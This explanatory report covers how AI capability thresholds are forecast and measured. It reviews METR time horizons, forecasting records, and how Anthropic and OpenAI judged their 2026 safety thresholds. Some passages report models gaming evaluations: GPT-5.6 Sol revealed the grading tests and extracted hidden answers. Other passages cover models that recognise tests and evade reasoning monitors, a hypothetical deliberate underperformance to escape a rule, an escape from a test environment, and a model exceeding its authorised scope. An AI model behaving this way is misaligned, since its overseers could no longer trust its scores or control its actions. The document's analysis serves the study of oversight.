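There is some evidence that real systems behave like this. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found such slowing before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to one lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared after the food web had begun to change, but more than a year before the change was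 complete.

The method fails if a large shock arrives without notice. In the model, any shock that pushes x down by more than 2√a tips the system. At a = 1, a shock of 2.1 is enough, even though measurements taken the day before would have shown a fast recovery. The method also fails if conditions change too quickly. If the time unit is a year and a drops from 1 to below zero in a month, nobody has time to observe a slow recovery. Observers may also be watching the wrong variable, such as the lake's temperature instead of its plants. Even if they watch the right one, some systems tip without slowing down first, and a slowdown doesn't always lead to tipping.

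Nobody has yet identified a suitable variable for AI. The method requires one that normally returns to a resting level after a shock, whereas the best model scores keep rising. In theory, the speed of software progress could work, because the burst that follows automation fades more slowly as *r* rises towards 1. An eightfold burst that lasts for seven doublings of efficiency at *r* = 0.7 would last for 27 at *r* = 0.9 (3 ÷ (1/0.9 − 1) = 27). But to observe this, a developer would have to stop adding chips and staff for years.

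### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A different worry is that AI systems might gain a dangerous ability with no intermediate stage to measure. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was much better at it. The researchers concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

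Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 70 per cent of the time scores 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰). At 90 per cent per digit it scores 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it scores 90 per cent. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore produces a sudden jump in the score. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

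This is reassuring for forecasters, who can score each digit instead of the whole answer, but less so for safety, because some real tasks are all-or-nothing. A break-in that needs ten steps in a row fails if any step fails, so a fairly small improvement in each step can take a model from harmless to dangerous.

Later work has shifted the dispute away from scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes the results fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. The chance of learning the skill changed gradually with size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

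MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) addresses the same question for whole jobs. It notes that METR's data suggest rapid surges, with models going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Steady growth in time horizons produces such surges. If the horizon doubles every four months, a task eight times too long for a model today will, in two years, be an eighth of the length a model can manage. The MIT researchers present their own results as overturning this picture, in favour of broader and steadier gains. Both groups describe changes that take years, so people who test models regularly should see most abilities coming. Predicting the month in which a model will first complete a particular dangerous task is harder.

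### The trend in time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, found that the horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure, about 3.6 months, comes from a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

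The table combines METR's published results with the rounded figures in Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 75 to 350 minutes |
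| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts whose times were used to measure task length also started each task without background knowledge, so the horizon is closer to what a newly hired contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

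The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also be much harder to achieve from one starting point than from another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon is near the bottom of the two-to-30-minute range, and o1's is near the top. Later gains were harder to achieve, which makes them more impressive than the same multiples would have been in 2023.

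Critics also question the human times that the scale is based on. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers on contrived tasks, so the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this objection by varying the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any given horizon by only about four months. The check did not test for the possibility that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself. Nor did it address the objection that the tasks are contrived.

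In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. METR compared curves of that shape with a plain exponential in 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But the test could easily miss the start of an acceleration. If the horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time, then after a year the horizon would be only 1.3 times as long as under a steady four-month doubling. That difference is far too small to see in a figure as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. After two years, the horizon would be 6.5 times as long as under the steady doubling. Combining results from many models removes some of the noise, but not errors that all the results share.

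### When the tests ran out

METR can locate a model's limit only with tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

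The next problem was cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more of it than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

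| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. For this model, METR was therefore using the trend to interpret a measurement that was supposed to test it.

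On 20 November, METR published a new set of tasks with an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks have therefore made it possible again to measure progress on work that a program can check, but they only partly measure the abilities that matter most for choosing research directions.

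Data from inside companies give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

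Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such figures with the benchmarks at an 80 per cent success rate. He estimates that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart and the ECI predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did.

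Part of the gap comes from the 80 per cent bar. In OpenAI's October figures, doubling a task's length lowers success only from 46 to 35 per cent. When success falls this slowly with length, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot. Extending the same curve gives the same agents a horizon of over two hours at 50 per cent and about 16 minutes at 80 per cent. A company that checks every result might care more about the 50 per cent horizon, while one that wants to leave agents unattended would care about the 80 per cent horizon. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of real research, but it does not show that research agents have stopped improving, since their success on the longer tasks at least doubled in seven months.

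METR has also tried to measure AI's value to research in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human researcher achieves more improvement than an AI for the same money. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Tracking whether this figure rises from thousands of dollars to millions would come closer to measuring what determines whether AI progress speeds itself up. So far METR has used only one contest, its estimates of human costs are very uncertain, and the newest models might do much better.

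### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-designed test can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

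OpenAI and Apollo found that a model's ability to recognise tests could distort a safety result. In September 2025 they reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested, and it misbehaved less when it recognised a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

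Newer models recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. The signs are only a lower limit on how often a model recognises tests, because it may do so without writing that down.

A model that recognises a test could distort measurements of its ability as well as of its behaviour. Suppose a rule applies to any model that completes half of a set of research tasks. A model that could complete 60 per cent but deliberately failed a fifth of those would score 48 per cent and escape the rule. No evidence shows that this has distorted METR's horizons, and Sol's cheating raised its score rather than lowering it. However, METR did notice that Sol reasoned about the test environment, and concluded from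 its open misbehaviour that a future model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because it could have learned to avoid detection.

### The record of forecasts

People can also anticipate a threshold by forecasting its date, and some of those dates have now passed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other subjects. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) started a forum thread comparing the curves in *AI 2027* with GPT-5's results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she had made less than two months earlier.

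| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 | July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | the same, in 2030 | July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, by the end of August 2025 | about 75% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025 | early 2026 |
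| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 12 hours in February, about a working week in November |

The tournament's forecasts were the furthest off. Superforecasters gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The institute now runs a regular panel of experts. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

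The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. When its forecasters graded their scenario in early 2026, they found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, although most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the human-level AI that the scenario placed in mid-2027 would arrive in autumn 2028. The scenario's steepest curve had the horizon at 80 per cent success reaching four hours by December 2025. In August, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, which one commenter in the forum thread called strong evidence against that curve. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

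Cotra started from METR's trend and allowed for a possible acceleration. Her central estimate of 24 hours was too low, but she had given a one in five chance to more than about 40 hours, roughly the working week that Faisal reports. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, and no model exceeded eight hours until February 2026.

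These errors of months are small compared with the tournament's errors of five to ten years, but the two are not strictly comparable. Forecasts made within a year of the event are easier, and the forecasters could choose questions with a clear trend. Forecasters have also reversed themselves within the same year, which makes their forecasts hard to plan around. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo, who had moved his dates later, said in November that the intelligence explosion would be "happening in 2027 after all".

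### Which thresholds people have seen coming

People have been best at predicting levels on a scale they were already measuring. Those who extended a recent trend usually came within months of the right date, while those who relied on expert opinion could be off by a decade. People have been worse at predicting what a score would mean in practice. A model can now complete a week-long benchmark task about half the time, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's four-hour research tasks.

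People recognised the change in the speed of progress only after it had begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September 2026, and METR's report followed in November. By then, the acceleration at Anthropic was about a year old. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express quotes it. Those signs are a leading indicator, but a vague one, with no number that a government could use to decide when to act.

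No one has a track record of predicting points of no return. *Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues, who thought that researchers might find the thresholds of lakes, grazing land and the human body because they can watch those systems tip repeatedly. Nobody has watched a society lose control of advanced AI, so researchers have no earlier case from which to learn how far away the threshold is or which measurement would change first.

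## How two developers judged their own thresholds in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that it had crossed a serious threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's threshold concerned the speed of its research, and the company's judgment changed from "not yet" in August to "met" in November. OpenAI's concerned how much its model GPT-6 Astra could do in a cyberattack, and the company went from doubt to a decision in less than four weeks. Each company had written its own threshold and held most of the evidence for judging it.

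### Two routes to Anthropic's threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with the company's later statements. The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. The first is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the baseline rate at which the company's models improve.

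Under the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace only by hiring more people or buying more chips would therefore not meet the threshold, nor would one whose AI had given research a single boost that was already fading.

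The baseline is more open to dispute. Anthropic compares its current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has observed without such help. Suppose an index would rise 15 points a year without AI, but once rose 18 points a year for a long stretch before AI could do research. A current pace of 30 points a year is double the first figure but about 1.7 times the second. Nobody can now directly measure what the pace would be without AI, because Anthropic's staff use Claude throughout their research.

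According to the policy, doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments still take time to run.

Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold during the year, so its February and August reports did not apply exactly the same test. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), includes a section on the change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new version more detailed and harder to parse, but acceptable.

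### The February report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

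METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was small. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not do a researcher's job, one in six of Anthropic's whole staff might have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 would miss all of the dissenters about 5 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁶ = 0.05). METR also criticised the framing of the questions and the coarse choice of answers, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

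Another criticism had more to do with the threshold. METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A survey about whether Claude can replace a researcher would not detect this speedup, because Claude could make every researcher much faster without being able to replace any of them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed from the report's evidence alone, but its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and more leading indicators. It later updated its review to allow for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but still found the report's evidence inadequate.

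### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner quotes the company's statement that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident than before, and it now rated the risk from automated research as low instead of very low. It was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it believed that its AI models had since been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trend.

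The unpublished version put Anthropic closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the unpublished version, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

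If the old pace was 15 points a year, a factor of 1.97 means 29.6 points a year, and a doubling means 30. No existing index could reliably detect a difference of half a point a year. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company still had a comfortable margin.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The review also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it. These judgements are compatible, because someone who gives a crossing a 30 per cent chance can find it plausible and still lean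 against it.

The August report also described Model 2, which Anthropic had built for internal work and the public could not use. thezvi notes that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Yet Model 2 led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic had not trained Model 2 in the general skills that the index rewards. If so, the index could understate progress in the abilities that speed up AI research. The substitution test also produced an odd result, because Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, higher than the newer Mythos 5.

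### Why the evidence arrives late

Even a clear doubling of the pace would take months to show up in an index. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and suddenly starts rising by 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. After three months it would be only 3.4 points above the old trend, and after six months it would be 6.8 points above.

Individual models score a little above or below any trend. If this scatter is typically 3 points, a single model would need to be about 6 points above the old trend before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At a pace of 28.5 points a year, that gap takes more than five months to develop. The table also shows the two ends of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's acceleration, which The Indian Express reports as 1.5 to 2.8.

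| New pace, compared with the old | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months | Time until the gap reaches 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 9.6 months |
| 1.9 times | 3.4 points | 6.8 points | 5.3 months |
| 2.8 times | 6.8 points | 13.5 points | 2.7 months |

More models shorten the wait. If a company finished four models at about the same time, the scatter in their average would be half as large, and a gap of 3 points would be enough. In the middle row, the gap reaches 3 points after 2.7 months. Anyone who can see unreleased models therefore has an advantage over someone who must wait for each launch. But extra models do not remove errors that all the scores share. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally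 well.

If a model takes three months to train and test, the faster research behind it began at least three months before its score appeared. This delay adds to the 5.3 months in the example, so a company relying on the index would recognise the change more than eight months after it began.

It takes much longer to tell whether the pace has fully doubled. In this example, factors of 1.9 and 2 differ by 1.5 points a year, so by the same rule it would take four years to tell them apart. An index can show within months that progress has sped up, but four years is too long to wait for confirmation that the pace has doubled, so Anthropic had to decide how much doubt to accept.

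Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Zinner argues that this is why the policy lets the company act on what it expects. If Anthropic waited for the scores, it would be deciding on the safety of research it had already done.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic announced its change of position in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed the statement on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days. The table combines Zinner's comparison of the versions with the other statements from those weeks.

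| Date | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | original prospectus | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | first amendment | this had already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | the July models had plausibly crossed it |
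| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic does not consider that this model has met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | second amendment | Anthropic has met it |

Within a week of the original filing, Anthropic replaced a warning that something might happen with an admission that it had happened. This is direct evidence that the lag affects developers with full access to their own data as well as outsiders. In the 10 November version, Anthropic kept the admission but removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

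Anthropic reached the new determination by considering its general pace of improvement and the models it expected to build next, not the performance of its existing ones. This explains how it could give a different answer a day earlier in the system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). In the card, Anthropic assessed only Mythos 5.2 and wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The filing covered the whole series of models. A company might reasonably expect its next few models to continue a doubled pace of progress even if they all still needed human researchers.

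The determination came five days after METR published its findings, from which Ajeya Cotra had already concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It also came just before the company went public. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) dates the pricing of the shares to 18 November and the start of trading to 19 November. American law can make a company liable for misleading omissions from a prospectus, which may be why Anthropic disclosed the determination there first. Investors reading the second amendment would have found it, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

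Anthropic had yet to publish a fuller account. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the analysis he promised on 5 November would also cover where the company stood against its policy. The Mythos 5.2 system card also promised more soon on trends in acceleration. On 12 November, the latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August risk report.

### How far outsiders could check

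In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner points out that METR could not publish the forecasts either, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's broader study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), included "forecasts of metrics for future models".

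The expectation clause lets a developer make a determination earlier, but it also makes the determination harder to check. If it had been based on past scores, an evaluator could have taken the scores of released models, tried other baselines and seen whether the result still held. With a forecast, outsiders have to either trust the forecaster or wait, and by then the decision has already had its effect.

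METR's access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but unlike a bank examiner's access, theirs remains at the company's discretion.

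METR was still able to publish its conclusion that the public report had understated the acceleration. Because that conclusion embarrassed Anthropic, its publication is some evidence of METR's independence. The case for independence would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

### What Anthropic's declaration set in motion

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to automated research by working towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic warned investors that it might otherwise lose sight of processes that people could then find difficult to understand and control. For example, if thousands of agents were changing the code that trains the next model, no team could read every change,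 and a fault that one agent introduced could pass into that model unnoticed.

Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. It wants its internal testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic meant to have taken serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. If so, the declaration made those steps due immediately. In the filing, however, Anthropic wrote only that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

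In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In thezvi's reading, the policy's firmest elements are the regular risk reports, a published roadmap for safety work, and the power of the chief executive, the board and others to veto major advances in capability.

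In his commentary on the August report, thezvi predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expected developers to take precautions with a model that was plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. Anthropic did better than the first prediction, since it declared the threshold met even though its own system card gave it a reason to wait. The declaration also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had under a policy that required a halt. Anthropic has since chosen to slow down, with a six-week delay that Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says will last until January.

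### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's threshold comes from its Preparedness Framework, which grades the dangerous abilities of its models and whose highest level is "Critical". In the framework's 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, not only before release.

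On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached this level. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level in cybersecurity. According to Axios, it planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a public version of Astra that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

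The Critical designation therefore did not prevent the release, but it affected who could use which abilities. The pause on internal work is more revealing because it came before OpenAI had reached a conclusion. By saying it could not rule out the Critical level, the company put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to treat Astra as less dangerous.

By August, OpenAI already had practical evidence that its systems could break into an outside company, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It also had an easier question to answer than Anthropic did. A developer can test one model on a series of attacks and may learn enough within weeks. Anthropic was judging the pace of research, which no single test can measure because it depends on many models over time. Some of the difference between 25 days and several months therefore comes from what the companies were measuring.

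### Acting on doubt and acting on a trend

Anthropic might still have acted sooner if it had applied OpenAI's standard. Its private report called a doubling plausible, which is close to saying it could not rule one out, although it said publicly that the factor was below 2. The two companies were in similar doubt in August. OpenAI treated the doubt as a reason to tighten its controls, while Anthropic considered its threshold unmet until November.

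Whether doubt is enough to justify precautions depends on the costs. Suppose that early precautions would cost $20 million and, if the threshold has been crossed, would prevent an average of $400 million of harm. They are then worth taking whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 5 per cent (20 ÷ 400). This could hold even though most researchers leaned against a crossing, since they could still put the chance well above 5 per cent.

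Such a rule produces many false alarms. If a company declared a threshold met for ten successive models, each with a 10 per cent chance of having crossed it, it should expect to be wrong about nine of them. Staff and customers might start to treat the declarations as routine, and the company would be tempted to weaken the precautions they trigger. Basing declarations on a trend avoids some of this, because the company then waits until it has a positive reason to expect a crossing. But if the trend must first appear in lagging data, the company may react months after the change.

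A developer can limit the harm from false alarms by deciding on precautions separately from the final verdict, as OpenAI did in August. Anthropic could have started full monitoring of its automated research as soon as a doubling became plausible, and waited for better evidence before making a formal determination. If the doubling had turned out not to be real, the company would have lost some money and staff time, but it would have kept records that METR or another evaluator could use to judge the next case.

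## Can the course be changed after a threshold is crossed?

Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November 2026, and twenty days later its chief executive announced that the company had put off training its next model. Whether such a change comes too late is an old question about technology. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, describes a dilemma in which people can change a young technology cheaply but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

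Lead in petrol followed this pattern. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. A few doctors warned of poisoning, but nobody had measured what low doses did to children. By the time governments had that evidence, car makers had spent decades designing engines around leaded fuel, and many countries waited for the old cars to wear out. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

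Governments eventually got rid of it, so Collingridge's dilemma is weaker than a point of no return. Changing course becomes harder, but not necessarily impossible. Collingridge advised assuming that some decisions will turn out badly and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher put a value on keeping options open in a 1974 paper about building on wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, the freedom to decide later has value, and the government should count the loss of that freedom against building now.

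The same reasoning applies to a company with a new AI system. Suppose the company gains 20 if the system is safe, which is 90 per cent likely, and loses 100 if it is not. The expected value of going ahead immediately is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Waiting costs 3, and the company abandons the system if it finds a danger.

| What the company learns by waiting | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
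| whether the system is safe | 0.9 × 20 − 3 | 15 |
| enough to catch half of the unsafe cases | 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 − 3 | 10 |
| nothing | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 − 3 | 5 |

Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the company can recognise the danger in time. With these numbers, its tests must catch more than 30 per cent of unsafe systems without raising too many false alarms. If the tests catch half of the unsafe systems but also reject more than one safe system in nine, the company would do better to go ahead at once.

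The result also depends on the loss of 100 being permanent. If the company could withdraw an unsafe system quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, going ahead immediately would be worth 17, more than waiting is worth even with perfect tests. The case for waiting is strongest when a step is hard to reverse and tests are likely to reveal the danger beforehand.

### What the companies stopped or delayed

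OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to make its research environments more secure and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

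The next month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that it could work on safety and security. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that this came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

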